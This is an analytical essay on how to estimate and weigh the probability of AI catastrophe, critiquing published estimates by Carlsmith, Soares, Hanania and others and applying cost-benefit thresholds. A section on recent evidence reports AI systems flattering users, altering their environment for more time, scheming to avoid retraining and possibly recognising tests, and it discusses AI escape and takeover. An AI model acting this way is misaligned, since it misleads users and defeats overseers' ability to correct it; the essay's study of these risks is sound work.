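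Ćirković and his co-authors give an example in which the true risk is 5.5 times the observed frequency. Before each generation there is a 50% chance of an eruption, and life survives one eruption in ten. Among planets where life survives, eruptions occur in 1 generation in 11, because 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that someone who observes a frequency of 1 in 11 should infer a true rate of 50%.

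Suppose Jack's record covers 22 generations and contains 2 eruptions, neither fatal. The survival of life favours a rate of 1 in 11 over a rate of one half by about 79,000 to 1, because life on a planet with the higher rate would almost certainly have died out. Given survival, finding as many as 2 eruptions favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1. Together, these two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. People who see a bias have considered only the second ratio.

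Commenters on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about the paper, test this with another example. Someone assigns 50% probability each to a yearly extinction risk of 1/2 and one of 1/10. After one safe year, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk to 0.25 / 0.70, or about 36%. With two planets, one theory of how to reason about one's own existence gives 38.5% instead. A commenter attributes this small difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers will ever exist. Staying at 50% would require an unusual theory, and nobody in the discussion could find anyone who defends it. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reached a similar conclusion earlier.

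Thomas seems right to reject at least the claim that survival tells us nothing. His argument also undermines Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the safety case for particle colliders. Using their model, he finds that planet-destroying disasters are typically at least 4.5 billion years apart, compared with their bound of 2.5 billion at the same confidence level. If he is right, Ord and his co-authors were wrong to count the original reasoning as flawed, though their other examples of expert error still stand.

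The dispute also affects whether failed prophecies should reassure us. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* suggests that they should not, since only people whose ancestors survived are around to count them. On Thomas's view, failed prophecies are evidence against similar predictions, but weaker evidence against a prediction about a technology that did not exist at the time.

### Choosing a base rate

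Forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar cases. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. The table compares some rates, assuming that each stays constant for a century:

| Event | Yearly rate | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe killing at least 1% of people | 1 in 50 | 87% |
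| Catastrophe killing at least 10% | 1 in 500 | 18% |
| Natural extinction, most cautious limit | below 1 in 14,000 | below 0.7% |
| Natural extinction, limit from the genus *Homo* | below 1 in 870,000 | below 0.012% |

In the first two rows, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is one tenth as frequent. If this pattern continued to extinction, the risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year, and we would expect about 40 extinction-level catastrophes in humanity's 200,000 years. Humanity has survived, so the pattern must not extend that far. One reason, given in *Extinction of the human species*, is that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across a wide range of environments and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves. This supports From the New World's rejection of 1% as a minimum probability for unprecedented disasters.

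A base rate for AI is harder to choose. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of the kind it counts. If there have been 100 important ones, that record rules out only rates above about 3% per technology. The same analysis compares AI to organisms that copy themselves and adapt quickly, and to coordinated groups of people seeking power, both of which have often caused disasters. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with an expected 4% or so, and human hunters were probably a major cause.

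Sceptics and pessimists can start from different priors by choosing different reference classes, such as past technologies or mammal species. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces, are about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with people's. The second is about 1,000 times the first, a difference of about 10 bits. Humanity's record of survival supports the first figure, but the second requires reasons to think that AI differs from older dangers.

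### Can evidence correct a framework?

The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, from 2026, argues that evidence cannot settle such disagreements before a catastrophe happens. Its main argument has four steps:

1. A framework for thinking about AI works like a programming language, in which some explanations are short and others long. One framework, based on a paper by Nick Bostrom, treats advanced AI as risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Another, based on a parable by Yudkowsky, treats it as an incoming asteroid.
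2. If longer explanations get lower priors, dangerous futures start out improbable in one framework and probable in the other.
3. Until a catastrophe happens, the dangerous and the safe hypotheses predict the same events, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1.
4. The posterior odds therefore stay close to the prior odds, and more data of the same kind will not produce agreement.

Even after averaging over many hypotheses, the probability of catastrophe can depend heavily on the framework used to measure simplicity. Suppose one group of hypotheses makes catastrophe 80% likely and another makes it 2% likely. If one framework favours the dangerous group by 10 bits and a second favours the safe group by 10 bits, they give catastrophe overall probabilities of about 79.9% and 2.1%. If each preference is only one bit, the probabilities are 54% and 28%. The invariance theorem limits how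 much the frameworks' odds can differ, based on the length of the programs that translate between them, but that limit may be too wide to be useful.

The essay adds that the same event can support opposite conclusions under the two frameworks. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, this is a sign under one framework that AI is outrunning human control, and under the other a warning that will prompt governments to act. Definitions are also a problem, because no finite period of observation can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" when a recovery might still come later. This matters less for extinction, which is much easier to define.

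A commenter replied with the case of aliens who see a moon-sized meteor approaching their planet. They have never experienced such an impact, but they can work out from physics what it would do. Arguments about AI likewise rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and we already have a great deal of evidence about all of these. The author answered that nobody disputes how meteors work, but people do dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. Even a large amount of data can't help settle that dispute if both sides predict all of it.

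The fourth step follows from the third, but the third is too strong. Views about how AI systems behave often predict different experimental results, and small differences add up. Suppose each of a series of independent tests has a 60% chance of finding deception under one view and a 50% chance under another. If the first view is right, each test favours it by about 0.03 bits on average, so supplying 20 bits takes nearly 700 tests. If the chance under the first view is 90% instead of 60%, and that view is right, about 38 tests are enough. The security flaws could also help to distinguish the frameworks, because people can check whether governments act on the warning.

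The argument is much stronger against hypotheses built to match the evidence so far. "AI systems are safe" and "AI systems will behave well until they can take control" make the same predictions about ordinary behaviour today. Only a different kind of evidence, such as evidence from the systems' internal workings, could distinguish them, and little of it may exist. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) also finds little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and recommends using other tools alongside probability estimates. Without evidence that distinguishes the two hypotheses, a low estimate based on the simplicity of the safe one is no better supported than a high estimate based on the simplicity of the dangerous one.

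The essay's own remedy is to agree in advance on an event that should precede a catastrophe and on how to interpret it. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose a pessimist gives this a 60% chance of happening by some date and an optimist gives it 5%. If it happens, the evidence favors the pessimist's view by about 3.6 bits. If it doesn't happen by then, the evidence favors the optimist's view by about 1.2 bits.

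## Checking published estimates of AI catastrophe

Several writers have published estimates of AI catastrophe that give a probability for each step, so readers can check each one. The results range from under 3% to over 90%. Much of this range reflects disagreement about AI, but some comes from how each writer divided the question into steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose control can count. His estimate concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and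 they understand reasonably well what gaining power would achieve.

His argument has six premises, the same six that *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used for its survey:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
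| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the product would be only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios outside the chain.

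The chain passes several of the earlier checks. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the previous ones are true, and he allows for people's reactions. For instance, he expects a good number of smaller accidents before any trillion-dollar disaster, so his 65% for the fourth premise is the probability that people fail to respond adequately to those accidents.

He also warns that it is hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that people who avoid high probabilities will get a lower answer from a longer list. These are two of the errors Yudkowsky found in Silver's forecast. Carlsmith accepts that the third error applies too, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of his definition might seek power. He therefore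 calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

The estimate is a lower bound only if Carlsmith's six probabilities are right. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

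Two of his other doubts are reasons for a lower estimate. The whole picture seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, so a critic who lowers the 5% further because the story is specific would count the same doubt twice.

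To check the effect of the list's length, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which give 4.6%. He also restated it as a case for safety and got about 95%. But every number in the restated version is 100% minus the corresponding number in the original, so the two results had to add up to about 100%. Writing two separate chains and seeing whether they add up to 100% would be a much stronger test. Carlsmith doubts that his check removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

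### Where Soares disagrees

Nate Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and put the probability at 77%. His three premises closely match Carlsmith's short version:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
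| The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Both chains have three steps, so the number of steps cannot explain why one answer is 17 times the other. Most of the gap comes from the last premise. Soares expects governments and companies to respond incompetently. He also thinks few systems would be both powerful enough to cause a shocking disaster and weak enough for people to stop them afterwards.

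Soares thought even 77% was probably a little low, partly because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. When Carlsmith asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving only after 2070, Soares said he would then give humanity much better odds. The probabilities of the other premises therefore depend on when the first one comes true.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's question, which is whether humanity avoids a catastrophe. Lifland would ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If dangerous systems exist in 2070 but have not yet caused a catastrophe, that counts as survival under Carlsmith's question. Lifland thinks this framing may lead people to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith defends dividing the question into parts in *Draft report on existential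 risk from power-seeking AI*, arguing that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions it requires.

### The case that ruin is disjunctive

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that humanity needs three things to go right, and that a failure in any one of them is enough for ruin. Someone must have a strategy for using AGI that prevents global destruction, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (giving AI systems goals that are compatible with people's), and the organisations involved must be run well enough to manage the system safely.

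Middling probabilities push this estimate of ruin up, whereas they push down an estimate that multiplies the steps leading to catastrophe, just as they pushed Silver's down. Someone with no better idea who gives each of the three requirements for avoiding ruin a 50% chance, and treats them as independent, will conclude that ruin is 87.5% likely once AGI arrives. At 46% each, the figure is 90%.

The requirements also have common causes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the leading developers are highly competent, and that each requirement has a 90% chance of being met if they are and a 17% chance if they are not. Each requirement still has an overall chance of about 46%, but the probability of ruin falls from 90% to 71%, because competent developers tend to meet all three.

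Critics reply that the pessimistic case, which Yudkowsky and Soares later made at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many assumptions of its own. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. According to the review, the book also takes two other premises for granted. A review in Lawfare argues that the case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

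The arithmetic behind this objection is correct. If the case needs five premises, each must have a conditional probability of about 98% for the conclusion to reach 90%. But someone can assign probabilities that high if there are good reasons for each, so counting the premises does not refute the book.

The argument is also disjunctive at only one level. Ruin follows if alignment fails or the organisations fail, but alignment fails only if every approach to it fails. The claim that all existing plans are doomed is therefore a conjunction, with one part for each plan. If four independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 41%.

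Other steps in the pessimists' argument could hold in any of several ways. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, argues that AI could quickly outperform people in science and engineering through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. A sceptic who disputes one of these advantages has not shown that the others are too small to have this effect.

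### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from survival and ask what could bring it about. They give four answers:

1. **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
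4. **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of these holds. To get the probability of catastrophe, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each fails, supposing at each step that the earlier ones have failed. They work through several imaginary points of view:

| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
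|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of catastrophe is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chance of survival, which is 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist, a ratio of about 3. They also miscalculate the lower end of a range. If someone gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 32%, not 24%, to 81%.

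They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and support this with a simple calculation. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% to bring the risk down to 5%. The arithmetic is right, but many sceptics would readily accept 75%. The conclusion therefore depends on the case against each story, such as the argument that no company or country can risk stopping its AI development while its rivals continue.

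Cappelen and colleagues say that starting from survival moves the burden of proof onto sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. This may help expose assumptions sceptics have not examined, but it should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues may have missed routes to survival, so their estimate tends to be too high, while Carlsmith's tends to be too low because he may have missed routes to catastrophe. They fit some unusual cases into their four categories. For example, they treat misaligned AI systems that hold one another in check as a kind of oversight. For anything else, they suggest adding a fifth category of other survival stories. If it had a 10% chance of saving humanity when the first four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 5.6%.

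The two reports also cover different periods. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, so a ban has to last that long to count. They argue that even small risks accumulate over such a period, which makes oversight an unlikely way to survive. The same 5% estimate would therefore express a different view about this century in each report.

One survival story can also make another less likely. In an example from the paper, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. An estimator who counts the benefit of better oversight without lowering the probability of a ban would miss this.

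### Hanania's eight arguments

Hanania reaches his 4% in a similar way. He lists eight claims that he thinks would each prove the pessimists wrong and gives each a probability that, he says, he just made up:

- Greater intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns (25%).
- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy (30%).
- AI seeks power only if someone programs it to (25%).
- AI is benevolent by nature (10%).
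- AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around (10%).
- AI systems hold one another in check (10%).
- AI research stagnates indefinitely (35%).
- People are mistaken about what intelligence is (35%).

Multiplying the chances that each claim is false gives 12%. Hanania then allows a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the disaster and another 40% that politics would get in the way, which brings the figure to 4%. The 4% is the probability of a disaster that people could prevent, so the 12% is the right figure to compare with Carlsmith's.

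Hanania concedes that some of the claims overlap. The third is arguably part of the second, and the first is close to the eighth. Removing the first and third raises the 12% to about 22%. He replies that the list would be easier to divide further than to merge, and that spelling out every way to solve alignment would make the pessimists look worse. But if alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, dividing that possibility into ten ways it might be easy leaves the total at 30%.

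A more serious problem is that several of the claims could be true without preventing catastrophe. AI systems might hold one another in check for a while and then stop, or intelligence might bring diminishing returns and still be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each claim, when true, prevented catastrophe only 70% of the time, the 12% would rise to about 25%, even if all eight claims were independent.

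### The dispute over 2.6%

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, after checking with him what each stage meant:

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Probability, if the earlier ones failed | Catastrophe still possible |
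|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find other methods, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch dangerous systems and ban them worldwide | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered that he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also argues that his case differs from Silver's forecast, because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, while a misaligned AI that has given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone. This is a fair defence of his method, so the criticism has to be about particular numbers.

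Harms's best objection is to the third stage, which applies only if ordinary training has failed. Bentham's Bulldog supports his 70% there partly by citing reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training in many different environments, but he has already used those as reasons to expect success at the second stage.

Harms had taken the second stage to mean only training on people's ratings of a system's answers. He accepted a reader's correction that Bentham's Bulldog meant ordinary alignment methods in general. This weakens some of what Harms wrote about the second stage but strengthens his objection to the third, because it leaves fewer methods that have not already failed. The 70% still has some independent support, since Bentham's Bulldog also hopes that AI systems will do much of the alignment research.

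On the fourth stage, Harms lists five things that have to go right: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned. He calculates that if each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three, not 60%. This comes close to the mistake he is criticising. People will already have noticed an AI frightening enough to unite governments, so the five probabilities should not all be 80%. His better point is that the AI must be powerful enough to threaten everyone yet weak enough for people to catch, and the estimate needs a reason to expect a long enough period when both are true.

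Harms is also right to question the last 20%. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI might need to run experiments it could not hide. But by this stage people have failed to recognise the danger or to stop the AI, so it may not need to hide them.

The routes that Harms lists as missing include a single rogue system among many safe ones, a gradual loss of human power through economic competition, and deliberate misuse. Bentham's Bulldog estimates misuse separately at 8%, so leaving it out does not affect his 2.6% estimate for misalignment, but his total for AI could be as high as 10.6%.

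Suppose we accept Harms's objections in turn. Lowering the third stage from 70% to 30% raises the estimate from 2.6% to 6%. Using 33% for the fourth stage then raises it to 10%, and cutting the last stage to 5% raises it to 12%, which is nearly five times the original but still far from the book's near-certainty. Reaching 38% also requires cutting the second stage from 70% to 5%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about whether ordinary training works.

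Harms would replace the five stages with two: whether people build superintelligent AI, and whether it turns out fine if they do. He points out that the book's claim is conditional, so someone who expects a worldwide ban can still agree with it. The estimate to compare with the book's leaves out the first and fourth stages. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers then give a 7.2% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) of catastrophe if people build such AI and do not ban it in time.

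Harms also called the 2.6% a very confident estimate. Readers objected that how confident an estimate is depends on the prior probability. Someone who gave an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election would be wildly overconfident, although 55% is close to even odds. Both 2.6% and 50% need supporting reasons, because neither is modest in itself.

### How the division changes the answer

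Suppose someone knows nothing about AI and answers every question put to them with 50%. Their estimate of catastrophe then depends entirely on whose list they use:

| Division of the question | Catastrophe, with 50% for every item |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Bentham's Bulldog's five safeguards | 3.1% |
| The four survival stories | 6.25% |
| Harms's two stages | 25% |
| Soares's three requirements, once AGI exists | 87.5% |

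Harms gives a similar example in which someone asks about the risk in each of the next hundred years separately. A reassuring 1% risk a year again comes to 63% over the century.

People in these debates tend to give middling probabilities, though nobody answers 50% to everything, and the table shows the direction in which this tendency biases each list. Readers should ask whether some of Carlsmith's probabilities, and some of Soares's chances of success, ought to be higher. Using fewer stages does not remove the problem, because someone who gives a single probability for "it might turn out fine" may have forgotten several things this requires or several ways it could happen.

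### What has changed since 2021

People can now observe some of what Carlsmith had to forecast. As of December 2026, AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and surpass leading experts at some of them, which settles most of his first premise. Strategic awareness is the least settled part. When Harms wrote his reply, he thought that language models were still mostly focused on the user's request, but that this was changing rapidly.

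The second premise is also much more likely to be true now, because companies compete to build and sell such agents. Researchers at MIRI used to debate whether a superintelligent AI could talk its guards into letting it out of an isolated computer. Harms notes that hardly anyone discusses this now, because companies deploy AI so widely that few people take seriously keeping it off the internet. A chain that once included the step "the AI escapes onto the internet" should now give that step a probability close to 1.

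Evidence about misbehaviour is harder to interpret. Harms cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which learned to flatter users from training on human approval, and Sakana's AI Scientist, a research system that altered its own environment to get more time. In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude schemed to avoid training that would have changed it. These cases show that training can produce behaviour that developers did not want. GPT-4o also shows that a company may release a model with such a fault, which is a mild version of the third premise.

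These incidents do not show that the faults will last. A reader replied that Claude had often been confused and that later versions had not behaved this way. Harms agreed that ineptness could explain many of the incidents. Such incidents are about equally likely whether alignment is extremely hard or developers are correcting early mistakes, so they favour neither view strongly. The trend in such behaviour as systems grow more capable is better evidence, provided the systems have not just learned to recognise tests.

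No AI system has sought power in a way that did $1 trillion of damage, so the fourth and fifth premises still depend on forecasts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. They give the example of research on badly specified goals, which can show that a particular kind of failure happens but not how probable extinction is.

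The table shows what these developments could do to Carlsmith's estimate. Only the 2021 column contains his numbers, and the others are illustrations:

| Premise | 2021 | First two settled | Early arrival leaves less time | Warnings make people careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 55% | 40% |
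| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 70% | 45% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 9.9% | 16.5% | 5.1% |

Replacing the first two probabilities with 100% almost doubles the estimate, but the later probabilities need updating too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise partly reflected the 50 years that researchers might have to make progress, and they will have much less time if the systems arrive early. The numbers in the fourth column are higher for this reason. In the last column, years of visible but limited misbehaviour have made companies and governments more cautious, and the estimate falls back to 5.1%. Someone who accepts that the first two premises have come true can therefore end up at Carlsmith's original figure or at three times as much, depending on how they think people will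 respond.

### Adding the routes together

All of these estimates leave something out, because each describes one family of routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula with two:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that people build AI able to transform the economy, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. Two routes lead from there to catastrophe. In the first, the AI is misaligned, with probability p₃. In the second, it is well aligned, with probability 1 − p₃, but people cannot correct it, with probability p₄. If p₁ to p₄ are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first route contributes 12% and the second 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%. A critic who examined only the first route would miss nearly a third of the risk.

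Sienicki and Sienicki go further and reject any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every kind of AI catastrophe. They distinguish systems that act against their developers' intentions, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. These routes depend on different factors. Multiplying by 0.3 for the chance that AI becomes highly autonomous may be right for a runaway system, but a terrorist group could do great harm with a system that has very little autonomy, so applying the 0.3 to both would underestimate the chance of misuse.

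Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction. They argue that extinction needs a separate argument, since people live in many places and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Carlsmith's 5% includes futures in which everyone survives but humanity loses power, so his implied probability of extinction alone is lower. Despite Sienicki and Sienicki's objection, the chain rule still applies to any one route, and an estimator can still combine the results for different routes.

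A measure against one route to catastrophe may also make another more likely, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns. Restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies could keep it away from terrorists, but it could help a small group to seize power. Suppose the restriction cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse from 4% to 2% and raises the risk of a catastrophic seizure of power from 2% to 5%. If the two catastrophes cannot both happen, the combined risk rises from 6% to 7%, but an estimate that covered only misuse would show the risk halving.

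## Deciding how much concern a low probability warrants

The argument from many assumptions concludes that the catastrophe deserves little concern because it is improbable. Low probability alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the concern a risk deserves also depends on how bad the outcome would be and on the resources needed to make it less likely. For example, people are right to insure their homes against fire even though most of them will never have one.

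### A threshold for taking precautions

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. It lowers the expected loss from pL to (1 − r)pL, a saving of rpL, so it is worthwhile when rpL is greater than C, or

p > C / (rL).

If the probability halves, the amount worth paying for a precaution halves too. Concern should therefore fall in proportion to the probability rather than drop to zero at a cutoff such as 1%. A critic who wants people to neglect a risk has to show that its probability is below the threshold for every available precaution, which requires estimates of C, r and L as well as p.

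To apply this to human extinction, we need a value for L. American agencies estimate what people will pay for small improvements in safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the lives of the 330 million people in the United States are worth $3.3 quadrillion. This total excludes people in other countries and people not yet born.

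| Probability that everyone dies | Expected loss, counting only living Americans |
|---|---|
| 1% | $33 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $33 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $330 million |
| 1 in 26 billion | about $130,000 |

The first figure is more than the country produces in a year, so it indicates a very serious risk rather than a sensible budget. The last row uses Marcus's probability for the darker ending of *AI 2027*. Neglecting that ending would be reasonable if his number were right, but allowing for a 1 in 100 chance that his argument is mistaken raised the probability to at least 1 in 100,000, two rows higher.

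The chance that a large asteroid will kill everyone in the next ten years is about 1 in 10 million. Suppose a $100 million telescope survey would remove 90% of that risk by finding the asteroid in time to deflect it. The threshold is $100 million / (0.9 × $3.3 quadrillion), or about 1 in 30 million, so the survey is worthwhile. If it cost $1 billion, the threshold would be about 1 in 3 million and the survey would not be worthwhile.

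If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the same ten years, much larger sums are justified. A programme that costs $400 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is justified if the probability is above about 0.12%, which 1% easily exceeds. If the programme removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1.2%, and a 1% chance is too low to justify it.

### Two published calculations

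Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose that these lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest official figure they cite, and discounting by 7% a year, they calculate a benefit of $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive.

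The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the figure most open to doubt. Shulman and Thornley defend it only as a low bar, claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. However, the programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Research on AI safety and governance makes up at most $10 billion of the cost, and on the same assumptions it would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

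In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He starts from a 1% risk of death and a value of $10 million per life, so each person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid the risk. American output is about $85,000 per person per year. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is about 6% of that output each year, but spending this much is justified only if it removes the whole risk. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he models, even if he gives no weight to future generations. Spending nothing is right when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

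Some of the larger figures in his March 2025 draft look too high. In the central case he recommends spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which adds up to about 1.6 years' output. Yet in the same draft, removing all the risk that money can remove is worth only 0.6 of a year's output. The simple threshold supports a more modest conclusion, that spending 1% of output for ten years pays for itself if it removes at least a twelfth of a 1% risk.

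### Price on warnings and the burden of proof

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate the principle that higher stakes lower the bar for taking a warning seriously. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the boosters, had warned his managers about the seals six months before the launch. The day before it, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching would be too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers.

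A delay was cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose that losing the crew and the vehicle would cost $3 billion, and that waiting for warmer weather would cost $5 million and halve the risk. Waiting is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 300. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight is well above this even before allowing for the cold, while the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is far below it.

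Price argues that the burden of proof should be unequal when one kind of error is worse than the other. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas: emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so harmful, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI has to meet a very high standard of proof. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing the concern without the expertise to do so.

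Price's argument is about what people should do, and is not a reason to raise the probability itself. A doctor who orders a test for a patient with a 2% chance of a heart attack can still believe the patient is probably fine. Price also offers the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly 1 per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI. That limit is hard to defend, because the acceptable risk also depends on what people would have to give up to get the risk that low.

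One objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always claim that a disaster would be big enough. Price thinks the objection is reasonable and gives two replies. The first is that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. The second is that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. This second reply works against someone who accepts a 1% risk, but not against someone who puts the risk at one in a billion.

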